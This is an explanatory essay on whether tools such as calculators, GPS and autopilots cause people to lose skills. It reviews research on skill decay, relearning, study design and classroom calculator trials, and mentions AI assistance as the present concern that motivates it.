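# What calculators, GPS and autopilots show about losing skills to tools

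## What it means to lose a skill to a tool

Calculators, satellite navigation and cockpit autopilots each take over a mental task that people used to do themselves. People have relied on all three for decades, and for about as long critics have worried that users would become unable to manage without them. Researchers call this loss of ability deskilling. People now have the same worry about artificial intelligence (AI). *Is AI making us dumber?* (Rosen, 2026) describes studies suggesting that AI can weaken learning when it replaces effort, though tools that guide people instead of answering for them may do less harm. AI assistants are recent, so there is a longer record of what happens to people's abilities when they use the older tools.

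The popular claims about those older tools are that calculators ruined arithmetic, GPS (the satellite positioning behind phone and car navigation) shrinks the brain, and autopilots made pilots forget how to fly. British ministers once tried to ban calculators for all primary school pupils, as Judd reported in *Ministers want to ban calculators in class*, although their own curriculum advisers had looked for signs that calculators weakened young children's mental arithmetic and found none. In 2019 The Washington Post ran an opinion piece headlined *Ditch the GPS. It's ruining your brain*. Pilots and safety officials interviewed for Lowy's (2011) Associated Press story, *As planes become more reliant on automation*, blamed "automation addiction" for eroded flying skills. "We're forgetting how to fly," the airline captain Rory Kay said in the Butler Eagle's version of the story.

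Each claim combines several others. UCLA Health's *Navigating can help increase brain health* reports three findings in a single paragraph. Drivers following spoken directions had less activity in the hippocampus, a brain region important for spatial memory, than drivers finding their own way. Heavy GPS users in Canada had declining spatial memory. The hippocampi of new London taxi drivers grew as they learned the city's streets. Only the Canadian finding concerns a decline, because lower activity during one drive is not a loss and the taxi drivers were gaining a skill. The claim about pilots is just as mixed, since a pilot who fails to recover from a stall may have forgotten how, may never have learned properly, or may have noticed the falling airspeed too late.

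### Assisted and unassisted performance

Much of the confusion comes from conflating assisted performance, which is how well a person does a task with the tool, with unassisted performance, which is how well the same person does it without the tool. The distinction goes back at least to *Partners in Cognition* (Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, 1991), which separated effects *with* a technology, which occur while a person is using it, from effects *of* it, which appear later when the person works alone.

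Performance with a tool and ability without it can move in opposite directions. In *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021) gave 172 people a pattern-copying task in which they could rely on the display instead of their memory. Psychologists call this use of something outside the head to reduce mental work cognitive offloading. When the researchers made offloading harder, people did less of it and performed worse on the task, but they remembered the patterns more accurately in a surprise test. The copying results alone would not have shown this effect on memory.

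### Four things that people call skill loss

Non-acquisition means never reaching competence because the tool did the work during the learning period. A child who uses a calculator from the first lesson on multiplication may leave school without ever learning the times tables. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* (Macnamara, Berber and colleagues, 2024) describes a thought experiment in which a researcher could detect this. The researcher would randomly assign learners to practise a task with or without a good AI assistant. The assisted group should improve faster and perform better at first. When the researcher withholds the assistant, however, that group may do worse than the group that never had it, and nobody would have seen this gap while the assistant was in use.

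Non-encoding is narrower and means failing to take in particular facts because the tool made them unnecessary at the time. For example, a visitor follows the arrows on her phone from the station to her hotel and cannot find the station the next morning. Her ability to learn a route has not declined, but she did not use it on that walk.

Skill decay is a decline in unassisted performance because the skill went unused. A common example is an adult who did long division fluently at twelve but gets stuck halfway through at forty. Skill decay is the only one of the four that fits the ordinary meaning of "losing a skill".

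In a lapse of attention, the person still has the skill but is not watching when it is needed. A driver lets the car hold its lane and speed, glances at a message, and sees the brake lights ahead too late. Macnamara and colleagues distinguish this from skill loss by asking what would happen if someone removed the automation. A person who had been accepting a machine's output without checking it would no longer have that problem, because there would be no output to accept, but a person whose skill had decayed would still lack it.

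Medical writers use related terms. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing three together: deskilling is the erosion of a skill someone already has, never-skilling is the failure to develop one, and mis-skilling is learning bad habits from a tool's mistakes. The first two correspond to skill decay and non-acquisition. Mis-skilling matters a good deal with AI systems that give plausible wrong answers, but much less with calculators, which seldom give wrong answers.

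The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. To prevent non-acquisition, learners have to do more of the work while learning, which need not mean banning the tool. In an experiment with AI tutoring, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted learners to think about how they were using the assistant. Every form of help stayed available, but the feedback reduced their requests for complete answers and improved their unaided performance, while a reward changed neither.

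One remedy for decay is to bring back the practice that the tool displaced, which *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, calls the most straightforward fix in principle. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, recommends that pilots periodically fly by hand. The hotel guest needs to look at a map before setting out, or walk the route once with the phone in her pocket, rather than take a course in navigation. Braking practice will do little for a driver who was looking elsewhere. In that case the job of watching has to change, perhaps through shorter spells or more for the driver to do.

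Researchers disagree about how easy it is to notice that a skill has decayed. *AI as Teammate* treats decay as the most visible kind of failure, because people who used to pass their assessments start to do badly. Macnamara and colleagues expect it to be hard to notice, because a surgeon who operates successfully every week with an AI assistant has no reason to suspect that her own judgement has slipped. They can both be right, since decay is easy to see in an unassisted test, but a workplace where the tool is always on may never hold one.

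### What a study needs in order to show decay

To show that a tool caused a skill to decay, a study needs to measure the skill before people start using the tool, measure it again later without the tool, and compare the results with those of a group that didn't use the tool over the same period. Few studies do all three.

Without an earlier measure of the skill, a low score could mean either that the skill decayed or that the person was never much good at it. Casner and colleagues (2014), in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator and found their instrument scanning and manual control mostly intact, with more trouble in the mental side of flying. Given their training, the pilots could probably once do all of it, but a single round of testing cannot show how well each of them did it.

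If people keep using the tool during the final test, the study measures assisted performance and provides almost no evidence about skill. This is a common fault. *GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviewed nine experiments on wayfinding (choosing and following a route to a destination), and eight of them tested people while they were using GPS.

Without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of a tool from other changes over time. The Washington Post piece itself reported that navigation aptitude seems to peak at around 19, after which most people slowly give up memory-based strategies for finding their way. Some GPS users would therefore navigate worse at 40 than at 25 even if they had never used GPS.

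Researchers use a few standard designs, and each provides some of the evidence needed to show that a tool has eroded a skill. A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, which spreads strong and weak performers roughly evenly between the groups, so the tool probably caused any later difference between them. The trial can show this without a starting test, but it needs one to show that skill fell, since the same difference could arise if one group learned and the other did not. A before-and-after study tests the same people twice, which measures change but can't establish its cause without a comparison group. A correlational study measures tool use and skill across many people, usually once, to see whether the two are related.

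Randomised trials are the most convincing of these and the hardest to run for long enough. No airline will randomly assign some of its pilots to fly by hand for ten years. So trials tend to be short, and much of the evidence on long-term use is correlational. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes the existing evidence on AI as also largely correlational, drawn from surveys and interviews, and reports a series of randomised trials to fill the gap.

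### Effect sizes, and why people who use a tool may differ from the start

An effect size measures how large a difference or a relationship is, on a scale that can be compared across studies. For a difference between two groups, the usual measure is *d* (or its close relative *g*), which is the gap between the group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the average. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

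In a small driving experiment, *Assessing the Effect of a Visual Navigational System on Route-Learning*, ten people first drove a route with GPS and eleven drove it with minimal spoken directions. On a later test drive, the GPS group took the correct action at 71 per cent of intersections and the other group at 84 per cent. The standard deviations were about 8 and 6 points, so the 13-point gap is a very large effect (*d* = 1.81), though it comes from only 21 people. The experiment measured how far people failed to learn the route in the first place, not the decay of a skill they already had.

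The correlation, *r*, measures the relationship between two quantities and runs from −1 to +1. Squaring it gives the share of the variation between people that one quantity statistically accounts for. If the correlation between GPS use and navigation scores is −0.2, GPS use accounts for 4 per cent of the variation in scores (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). Topete, He and colleagues (2024), in *How is GPS used?*, class a correlation of 0.2 as small to medium, and calculated that they would need 191 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting one.

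A correlation of that size can appear even when the tool has done no harm. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, half are weak navigators who score 40 on an unassisted test and half are strong navigators who score 60. GPS has no effect on anyone's score, but weak navigators like it more, so 30 of the 50 use it, compared with 20 of the 50 strong ones.

| | GPS users | Non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Weak navigators (score 40) | 30 | 20 |
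| Strong navigators (score 60) | 20 | 30 |
| Average score | 48 | 52 |

The users score four points lower on average, and the correlation between using GPS and the test score is exactly −0.2. "4 per cent of the variation" can sound more trivial than it is, since here it corresponds to a 60–40 split. This link between tool use and weak skill is called selection, and it arises because weaker people choose the tool. A test given before anyone owned a GPS would have revealed it, because the same two groups would already have scored 48 and 52. Handing out the devices by coin toss would have removed it, except for chance differences between the groups.

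Selection of this kind does happen. *Offloading items from memory* describes an experiment by Risko and Dunn, who first tested people's short-term memory for letters without aids, then let them offload if they wished. Those with weaker memories offloaded more often. Confidence seems to matter too. In *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers*, healthy older adults who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective tests of navigation. Topete and colleagues point out that selection and "use it or lose it" could also feed each other, with unsure navigators turning to GPS and then getting less practice. A correlation alone cannot show which of these explanations is right.

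A meta-analysis statistically pools many studies into one average effect. Miola and colleagues combined 81 effect sizes from 18 studies, converting differences between groups into correlations to put all the results on one scale. For environmental knowledge, meaning what a person knows of a place's landmarks, routes and layout, the average correlation was −0.18, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (a range of plausible values for the true average) from −0.28 to −0.08. Pooling reduces the influence of chance but doesn't correct for selection, so averaging surveys that all share that problem gives a more precise result that is just as ambiguous. This average also mixes surveys of everyday GPS habits with experiments on learning a single place, so it cannot by itself distinguish decay from non-encoding.

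### Whether a lost skill matters

Even if a study passed every test and showed that a skill had decayed, the loss might still be a fair trade. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, in an Atlantic essay that Bownds (2025) excerpted in *The Age of De-Skilling*, recalls the old point that nobody knows how to make a pencil, because it takes foresters, miners, chemists and others, each relying on skills they do not have. Macnamara and colleagues also accept that fading skills may matter little where a machine performs almost perfectly, but they worry about fields such as medicine, where new problems keep turning up and a system can be biased, offline or wrong.

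Whether a skill has been lost and whether the loss matters are separate questions. The second depends on how often the tool fails, how much harm a failure does and whether anyone else can step in. The Associated Press story about pilots forgetting how to fly also reported that fatal airline accidents in the United States had fallen dramatically over the previous decade.

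## How quickly unused skills fade and how quickly they return

People lose skills they don't practise, whether or not a tool has taken over the task. Military reservists may train once or twice a year and then have to perform at short notice, and a doctor may go years between two uses of an emergency procedure. Research on such gaps gives a baseline for judging a tool's effect on skill. If an autopilot harms flying skill only by taking away practice, pilots who rely on it should lose skill no faster than pilots who stop flying altogether.

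### How much people lose, and how soon

The best-known estimate of skill decay comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis that pooled 178 results from about 50 articles. In a typical study, researchers trained people, tested them, and tested them again after a period without practice. A negative effect size means that people did worse on the second test.

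| Time without practice | Number of results | Average change (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 day | 3 | +0.02 |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | −1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | −1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | −0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | −0.65 |
| 91 to 180 days | 7 | −1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | −1.03 |
| More than 365 days | 3 | −1.27 |

Losses are large within the first week, but they don't grow steadily after that. People who had gone one to three months without practice seem to have lost less than people who had gone a week or two, probably because each row comes from different studies of different tasks, and some tasks are much easier to forget than others. The figure for gaps of more than a year comes from only three results.

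The paper's summary gives the loss after a year as a *d* of −1.4, slightly larger than the figure in its table. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average person after the gap does worse than about 92 per cent of people who have just finished training, which is a very large drop. The summary describes the average person as performing at "less than 92% of their performance level" before the gap, which makes the loss sound like only 8 per cent.

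Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, used far more data but covered only skills that involve physical movement, from putting a golf ball to inserting a breathing tube. To check the older work, Tatel first analysed only studies published by 1998. Accuracy fell by 0.13 standard deviations in the first week, compared with the 1.01 that Arthur and colleagues had found for skills of all kinds. Arthur's set included tasks such as memorising nonsense syllables, which people may well forget faster than work skills. For gaps of six months to a year, the two analyses found similar declines, of 1.12 and 1.03 standard deviations.

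Using studies from all years, Tatel estimated that performance falls by about 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy, and by about 0.06 on measures of speed, alone or combined with accuracy. Tatel's dissertation also compares these losses with how much people had gained from training.

| Months without regular practice | Training gain left: accuracy | Training gain left: speed | Training gain left: both together |
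|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 83% | 69% |
| 6 | 52% | 72% | 61% |
| 12 | 20% | 52% | 46% |
| 24 | none | 12% | 16% |

The later journal article, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that half the gain is lost after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 months for speed and 11 months for the combined measures.

The bottom rows of that table are less reliable than the top ones because they come from a straight line fitted mostly to short gaps. Gaps under a week made up 44 per cent of the total, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year. The length of the gap also explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between results on accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a smaller meta-analysis of 111 results, found a milder average loss (−0.38) and no clear linear relationship between the length of the gap and the amount lost. A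 single rate of forgetting for all skills would therefore be little use in planning training, because the loss depends heavily on the skill.

### Which skills last

Arthur and colleagues compared several kinds of task, averaging over gaps of all lengths. People lost more skill on mainly mental tasks, such as problem solving and decision making (−1.15), than on physical ones (−0.75). Losses were about three times as large for accuracy (−1.00) as for speed (−0.32). The loss was −2.07 when the setting or procedure changed between training and the later test, and −0.94 when both stayed the same. The larger figure is based on only four results, but it is worrying because emergencies seldom resemble training sessions.

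Flying an aircraft on instruments takes both physical control and memory, and Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) measured the two separately in *The Forgetting of Instrument Flying Skills*. They trained two groups in a simulator, giving one group twice as much practice as the other, and tested both again after four months without any. Control of the aircraft held up well, with statistically significant losses on some measures but none large enough to matter in operation. The losses in procedures, the separate steps a pilot carries out in order, were both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

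*The Doing*, Gawron's (2019) review of research on skill retention, adds details from the original 1960 report. One group had five training trials and the other ten, and the gap in practice was 120 days. The group with more training did better at every stage. People forgot more of the emergency procedures and those done in static conditions than of those done while the flight was changing. This is a problem because pilots get the fewest chances to practise emergency procedures in ordinary flying.

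Regulators used the experiment to help set minimum requirements for recent flying, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. US rules still let a pilot go much longer without practice before flying alone by sight than before flying on instruments.

One explanation for why people retain steering skills longer than a checklist is that a continuous task like steering gives them more practice per session. Someone learning to hold a heading makes hundreds of small corrections in a single session, while someone learning a start-up sequence goes through each step once. Steering also provides more cues about what to do next. A drifting needle shows the pilot which way to correct, and the result of that correction prompts another. In an arbitrary series of switches, the fourth switch doesn't suggest the fifth, so the pilot has to remember it.

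Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), in *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for the US space agency NASA, favoured this second explanation. They rejected the division of skills into two basic kinds and argued that procedures are usually just less organised in space and time. On that view, people should remember a procedure with a clear logic better than an arbitrary one of the same length. Some procedures do last. In an experiment Gawron describes, people who learned a conveyor painting process with 83 steps and 24 numerical settings showed no significant loss after 70 days.

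Tests may also measure some losses better than others, because a forgotten step counts as an error but slightly shakier control may not affect the score.

The meta-analyses only partly support the view that skill at continuous tasks lasts longer. Arthur and colleagues expected this but found the reverse, with losses of −1.04 on continuous tasks and −0.71 on fixed sequences. However, their continuous category included problem solving as well as steering and tracking, and most of its tasks were mental. Tatel, who studied only skills with a physical component, found that skill at continuous tasks faded more slowly on measures combining speed and accuracy, but found no difference on accuracy alone.

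### Practising beyond the first success

Overlearning means continuing to practise after first getting a task right. If a trainee needs ten attempts to complete a task without an error, five more attempts are 50 per cent overlearning. The extra practice may make the actions more automatic, so they take less concentration, and it gives the trainee more feedback and confidence. In one experiment that Gawron describes, 80 students learned to balance on an unstable platform. Four weeks later, those who had done 200 per cent overlearning had kept the skill better than those who had done none.

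Earlier reviewers had ranked overlearning among the strongest influences on retention. Arthur and colleagues found that it had almost no effect, but only 30 of their 178 results included any information about it, and the amounts of extra practice did not vary much. They also pointed out that people keep improving after their first perfect score, so some "overlearning" is just ordinary learning, which the test is too easy to detect.

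It is less clear whether extra practice slows forgetting or only raises the level people start from. A 1976 review of flying skills that Gawron quotes concluded that how much people forget depends mostly on the length of the gap and hardly at all on their initial skill. But in a study of simulated space missions, people who had practised 60 times lost twice as much as people who had practised 120 times. The advantage from extra practice may also disappear over time. In an experiment with 465 students on a tracking task, those with eight hours of practice were no better after two years than those with one hour.

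### Relearning

People usually relearn a faded skill faster than they first learned it. Gardlin and Sitterley, quoted by Gawron, concluded that people typically regained their final training level in fewer than half the trials the original training had taken. In a later experiment on simulated space flight, one warm-up run improved performance after gaps of up to six months, and five runs restored it fully.

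Seltzer and McBrayer (1971), in *A Study of the Effect of Time on the Instrument Skill*, tested seventy private and commercial pilots for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Gawron reports that the commercial pilots' performance kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified. Yet to become proficient again, they needed only 25 minutes of instruction on the ground and 1.5 hours in the air. Private pilots needed 50 minutes on the ground and 2.5 hours in the air.

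Quick relearning is little help to someone who has to perform a skill correctly on the first try. Tatel points out that "like riding a bicycle" describes relearning better than retention, since a returning cyclist wobbles and then recovers. The wobble does little harm, but the first minutes of resuscitation may decide whether a patient lives. In one study Tatel cites, only 5 per cent of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after certification.

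Relearning during testing also makes published estimates of decay too low. A study may report the average of ten attempts, nine of which come after people have had a chance to practice again. Tatel used the first attempt or block of attempts where a study reported it, but many did not. In 378 of the dissertation's 1,352 results, people scored higher after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, when people may still have been improving, but 122 were longer.

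### How often to refresh a skill

The findings on control and procedures suggest that different parts of a job need refreshing at different intervals. In the space-flight experiment, control of the vehicle declined only moderately for about the first three months. Performance of procedures had deteriorated badly after one month and was sharply worse at four. With only one refresher session a year, someone would spend a long period able to fly the craft but might not remember what to do when a system failed.

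Even occasional practice seems to help. In Tatel's analysis, chances to perform the task during the gap reduced the monthly loss of accuracy by 0.06 standard deviations, a large reduction given an average loss of 0.08. The benefit was not statistically clear for speed or for the combined measures, and studies that allowed practice may have differed in other ways. Gawron describes a more direct comparison of army trainees who had learned to operate a missile launch control panel. Those who returned at four weeks and again at six weeks did better at six weeks than those who first returned then.

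In another army study, soldiers who received refresher training did better than others on some tasks but not all. Some military pilots with desk jobs used to fly just enough to stay current, an arrangement known as proficiency flying. A 1967 study of 176 pilots found more deficiencies among these pilots than among those with regular flying duties, and more still among those who had flown this way for two years or longer. The two groups may have differed to begin with, but a later survey of army aviators also raised doubts about proficiency flying. It suggested that pilots would be better qualified, at lower cost, if they were excused from flying and then retrained before they returned.

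A refresher does not always need the real equipment. In a follow-up to the space-flight work, people had to land a simulated spacecraft after four months away from the task. One group, which had rehearsed without a moving display, had no crash landings and no significant loss of skill.

### When a tool does the task in front of you

Using a tool could damage skills less than disuse does, because a pilot using an autopilot still sees the aircraft being flown on every trip. Gardlin and Sitterley summarised earlier experiments in which mental practice, with no physical movement, significantly improved retention of physical skills. Physical practice worked better still, and any practice helped more when it resembled the final test. Arthur and colleagues considered mental rehearsal so close to practice that they excluded studies that used it. A pilot who thinks ahead of the autopilot, or a driver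 who guesses each turn before the GPS announces it, may therefore lose less skill than was measured in studies of disuse.

How quickly a skill fades depends a lot on what the tool leaves the user to see and do. A pilot using an autopilot can still watch the instruments move. A calculator shows the answer but not the working. A driver using GPS still gets plenty of practice at steering. But because the GPS announces the next turn, the driver has little reason to work out why it is the right one.

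The hard part of a procedure is often remembering the next step, and an automated system supplies that step. A user could therefore watch the correct sequence every day without ever having to remember it. The airline pilots in *The retention of manual flying skills in the automated cockpit*, who regularly worked with automation, had the most trouble with the mental side of flying, much as the trainees of 1971 did after four months without flying.

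## Calculators and arithmetic: what the classroom trials found

Most of the people in experiments on forgetting had already learned the skill that later faded. Children who use calculators at school are usually still learning arithmetic, so the main risk is that they never learn it, rather than that they forget it. Researchers have been testing this in classrooms since about 1970. Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, counted more than 120 studies of how calculators affect pupils.

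### The dispute of the 1970s

In 1974 the US National Council of Teachers of Mathematics encouraged schools to use calculators, although a basic one cost nearly $50. Within a few years prices had dropped and almost every home had one. Many teachers remained wary. Foxman and Duffin (1997), in *Who Is Being Sensible About Calculators?*, recall that American teachers' journals ran articles with titles such as "Mini-calculators: friend or foe?" As late as 1982, fewer than a fifth of American elementary teachers let pupils use calculators in mathematics lessons.

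Some supporters wanted to change what schools taught. In England, Plunkett argued in 1979 that the reasons for teaching standard written methods, such as long division, were out of date. Plunkett cited research in which 11-year-olds did more than half of their calculations without these methods. On this view, children should do more arithmetic in their heads and much less on paper.

In a 2005 report quoted by The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, the Thomas B. Fordham Foundation objected that calculators let young children get answers without thinking about numbers, which is what early arithmetic is supposed to teach. Henry Kepner, then president of the teachers' council, argued that pupils still have to decide what to do with the numbers before pressing any keys, and that a messy calculation can make them forget the question they were trying to answer.

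The two sides were partly talking about different skills. "Arithmetic" can mean recalling that 7 × 8 is 56, working out 12 × 15 in one's head, doing long division on paper, or recognizing that a problem calls for division. A calculator might weaken one of these skills without affecting another. Foxman and Duffin point out that early American reviewers who reported no harm to calculation meant pencil-and-paper skills, which people often fail to distinguish from mental arithmetic.

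### How a typical trial worked

In one fairly typical trial, *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities*, 175 sixth-grade pupils, about 11 or 12 years old, studied decimals and metric units for 30 to 50 minutes a day. They were in six classes, three in each of two schools. In each school, two randomly chosen classes used calculators and the third used only pencil and paper.

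According to Ellington, the trials she collected shared the same general design. Researchers used existing classes instead of assigning pupils to groups individually. One group used calculators and the other did not, but their lessons were otherwise equivalent. Both groups then took a test, usually straight after the lessons.

Keeping calculators away from the comparison group was hard. In *The effect of the hand-held calculator on mathematics achievement*, another sixth-grade trial, ten pupils in the pencil-and-paper group admitted using calculators at home. Excluding these pupils did not change the result, which favoured the calculator classes. Other trials probably had some unreported home use, which would make any effect of calculators, good or bad, look smaller than it was.

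Trials also differed in whether pupils could use calculators in the final test, which changes what the scores mean.

| | Test without a calculator | Test with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| **Lessons with calculators** | What pupils can do alone after learning with the tool | What pupils can do with a tool they know |
| **Lessons without calculators** | What pupils can do alone after ordinary lessons | What pupils can do with a tool they have not practised with |

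Only a test taken without a calculator can reveal a loss of skill. Hembree (1984), in *Model for meta-analysis of research in education*, called the difference between groups on such a test a "maintenance" effect. He called the effect when pupils had calculators during the test an "extension" effect. In the trials that Ellington describes, the comparison group had no access to calculators, so an extension effect is mostly a comparison between children with calculators and children without them.

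### What reviewers found when they combined the trials

The first reviews were cautious. Marilyn Suydam, who ran a calculator information centre at Ohio State University, examined 24 studies in 1976 and found most of them poorly designed, often with few pupils and short periods of calculator use. Her collection later grew to 75 studies of calculators in ordinary teaching. Barton, in *What Does the Research Say about Achievement of Students*, reports that these included more than 95 comparisons between groups. The calculator group did better in 43 of them, the other group did better in five, and 47 showed no significant difference.

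A tally like this gives little information about the size of the effects. It also treats "no significant difference" in a tiny study as good evidence that calculators made no difference. Not every early reviewer found the research reassuring. In a short 1982 review of 14 documents, Neubauer concluded that elementary schools should not use calculators and that pupils of below-average ability gained nothing from them.

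Three reviews of the research separated the results by type of test. In *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance* (1980), Roberts reviewed 34 studies of students from elementary school to college. Hembree did the first meta-analysis, of 79 reports from 1969 to 1982, and published it with Donald Dessart in 1986. Ellington updated it with 53 studies from 1984 to 2000, nearly half of them on graphing calculators. Her 2003 journal article covered 54 studies.

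| Review | Result when the test was without a calculator | Result when the test was with a calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts (34 studies) | Better computation in half of the elementary school studies | Stronger support for better computation |
| Hembree (79 reports) | Average pupils improved in computation and problem solving, except in Grade 4 computation; no benefit for weak or strong pupils | Weak and average pupils improved in both; strong pupils improved only in problem solving |
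| Ellington (53 studies) | Paper-and-pencil skills improved for weak pupils and for average high school pupils, with no change for others; problem solving improved in all grades | Pupils of all grades and abilities improved in both |

The gains were more widespread when pupils kept their calculators for the test, as one would expect. The middle column bears on skill loss, and it shows no harm except in Grade 4. If using a calculator in lessons generally stopped children from learning pencil-and-paper arithmetic, that column should have shown harm in other grades too.

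Hembree's evidence is somewhat less extensive than it looks. He calculated 529 effects from his 79 reports, or nearly seven per report, and several results from the same children are not independent. The trials mostly covered grades three to nine, and very few included the youngest children. On the other hand, most of the reports were doctoral dissertations, which students have to write up whatever they find, so dull or disappointing results were less likely to go unreported.

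It is less obvious why practising with a calculator would make pupils better at working without one. They may have attempted more problems, or harder ones. Suydam found that pupils with calculators used a wider variety of methods and were more willing to tackle difficult questions. They may also have enjoyed the lessons more, since Hembree and Ellington found better attitudes to mathematics among calculator users. Some teachers may also have taught the calculator classes differently.

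Research on older students gives some support to that last explanation. Barton reviewed 52 studies of graphing calculators and algebra software in courses from algebra to calculus. More than half found higher overall achievement among students who used the technology. But most of the studies that tried to isolate its effect, by holding the textbook, homework, exams and teacher constant, found no significant difference. For the written procedures of algebra and calculus, nine results favoured the technology group, nine favoured the comparison group and 33 showed no significant difference.

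In King's 1997 meta-analysis of 30 college-level studies, which Barton also describes, students taught with computers or graphing calculators did significantly better on procedures than the comparison group when they could use the technology in the test. Without it, they did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### The Grade 4 exception

The one harm Hembree found was in Grade 4, when American children are nine or ten, where "sustained calculator usage" appeared to damage basic skills. Barton's account limits this harm to average pupils, who did slightly worse at computation if they had used calculators, but better at problem solving. Calculators had no apparent effect on either skill among weak or strong fourth-graders.

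A slight difference of, say, 0.2 standard deviations would put the average child from the calculator classes at about the 42nd percentile of the other classes instead of the 50th. In a class of 30, that is a drop of two or three places.

The single bad result could be due to chance, since Hembree compared results by grade, ability, type of skill and type of test, and enough comparisons will produce a few meaningless differences. But calculators could plausibly cause trouble in grade four, when American schools usually expect children to master the multiplication facts introduced in grades two and three. A calculator may do most damage when a child should be memorizing answers. Hembree and Dessart took the result as a reminder that calculators "may not be appropriate for use at all times, in all places".

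Later syntheses did not find the harm again, but they did not repeat the same comparison. Hembree and Dessart added nine studies in 1992 and reported that the new data supported or strengthened their original findings on achievement. Smith pooled 24 studies from 1984 to 1995 and found no significant difference in overall achievement in Grades 4, 5 or 6, but a gain in problem solving could have hidden a small loss in computation. Ellington found that calculators neither helped nor hindered the paper-and-pencil skills of average pupils from kindergarten to Grade 8, but that result combined nine grades, so a problem confined to one of them might not show. The Grade 4 finding has therefore been neither confirmed nor clearly refuted.

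### What the trials could have missed

In 2008 the National Mathematics Advisory Panel, an expert group advising the US president, applied a much stricter standard. Its *Final Report* accepted only 11 calculator studies as rigorous enough, and only one of those was less than 20 years old. Together they showed little or no effect, good or bad, on calculation, problem solving or understanding of concepts over periods of up to a year. This is a more modest conclusion than Hembree's.

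The panel complained that many education studies fail to meet modern criteria for rigour. It wanted more trials with random assignment and enough participants to detect real effects. It also called for research on the long-term as well as short-term effects of calculators.

A small trial can miss a real difference. In the decimals trial, which had 175 pupils, a simple comparison between the four calculator classes and the two others would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. For the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.2, researchers would need almost 400 pupils in each group. These figures are optimistic in one way, because children who share a teacher tend to resemble one another and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated children. Testing pupils before the lessons helps to make up for this.

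A single trial could easily miss a small harm, but it would be much less likely to miss a loss of one standard deviation, which is roughly what Arthur and colleagues found after six months to a year without practice. Pooling dozens of trials also makes small effects easier to detect. The evidence is good enough to rule out that using calculators in mathematics lessons for a few months ruins children's arithmetic.

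But those children were still learning arithmetic the old way as well. Hembree's conclusion was about calculators used "in concert with traditional mathematics instruction", and Ellington's main results carry the same condition. Children taught this way still get practice at division on paper, so the trials cannot show what would happen to children who always used a calculator. Suydam did find 33 studies in which calculators came with special teaching materials. None reported harm, but nobody could separate the effect of the calculators from the effect of the materials.

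The trials also provide little evidence on whether skills last, because researchers usually tested pupils as soon as the lessons ended. Ellington looked for studies with a later test and found too few for a statistically significant result. She had even less evidence on whether pupils could apply what they had learned in other areas of mathematics.

The 2008 panel warned that if calculators interfere with what psychologists call automaticity, fluency in computation will suffer. A child with automaticity remembers the answer to 7 × 8 without working it out. A short trial might not detect this kind of harm. The panel had also surveyed algebra teachers, who named calculator use in earlier grades as one of their concerns. Their opinions matter, but a teacher cannot know how a weak fourteen-year-old would have done without a calculator.

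In England, the Education Endowment Foundation's more recent *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* summarises a review of international research on teaching children aged 9 to 14. The reviewers found that calculators can improve both calculation and problem solving, provided schools teach mental methods too. They suggest that primary pupils use calculators regularly but not every day.

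One of the foundation's examples shows why mental arithmetic remains useful to someone with a calculator. Before keying in 4271.3 × 289.6, a pupil should work out that the answer is roughly 4000 × 300, or 1,200,000. If the screen then shows about 123,000, she can tell she has pressed a wrong key. Other researchers have tested this kind of checking with calculators rigged to give wrong answers.

### Working out the answer before using the machine

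The best evidence that calculators can interfere with learning comes from an experiment on multiplication. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz, of Vanderbilt University, had third-graders spend one class period on multiplication problems. Some children worked out the answers themselves, while others read them from a calculator. All of them then took a test on both the problems they had studied and new ones.

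Education Week (2008) reported that using a calculator beforehand made no difference to the scores of pupils who already knew some multiplication, but lowered the scores of those who struggled with it. Working out answers themselves may even have helped the weaker pupils with problems they had not practised.

Psychologists already knew that people remember information better when they produce it than when they read it, a finding called the generation effect. McNamara and Healy (1998) had studied this effect in multiplication in *A Generation Advantage for Multiplication Skill and Nonword Vocabulary Acquisition*. *Expediting arithmetic automaticity* (Pyke, Bourque and LeFevre, 2018) offers a related explanation, that trying to recall something makes it easier to recall later. A child who hesitates over 7 × 8 may try to remember the answer before working it out, and each attempt is a little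 practice at remembering, but a child with a calculator has no reason to try. However, not every experiment has found that practice without a calculator leads to better results.

This seems to conflict with Ellington's meta-analysis, in which weak pupils were among those whose paper-and-pencil skills improved. But the calculator replaced an hour of practice in the Vanderbilt experiment, while the trials Ellington analysed added it to ordinary lessons, where weak pupils still had to do arithmetic on paper. If that explains the different results, the amount of practice a calculator displaces matters more than whether a child has one.

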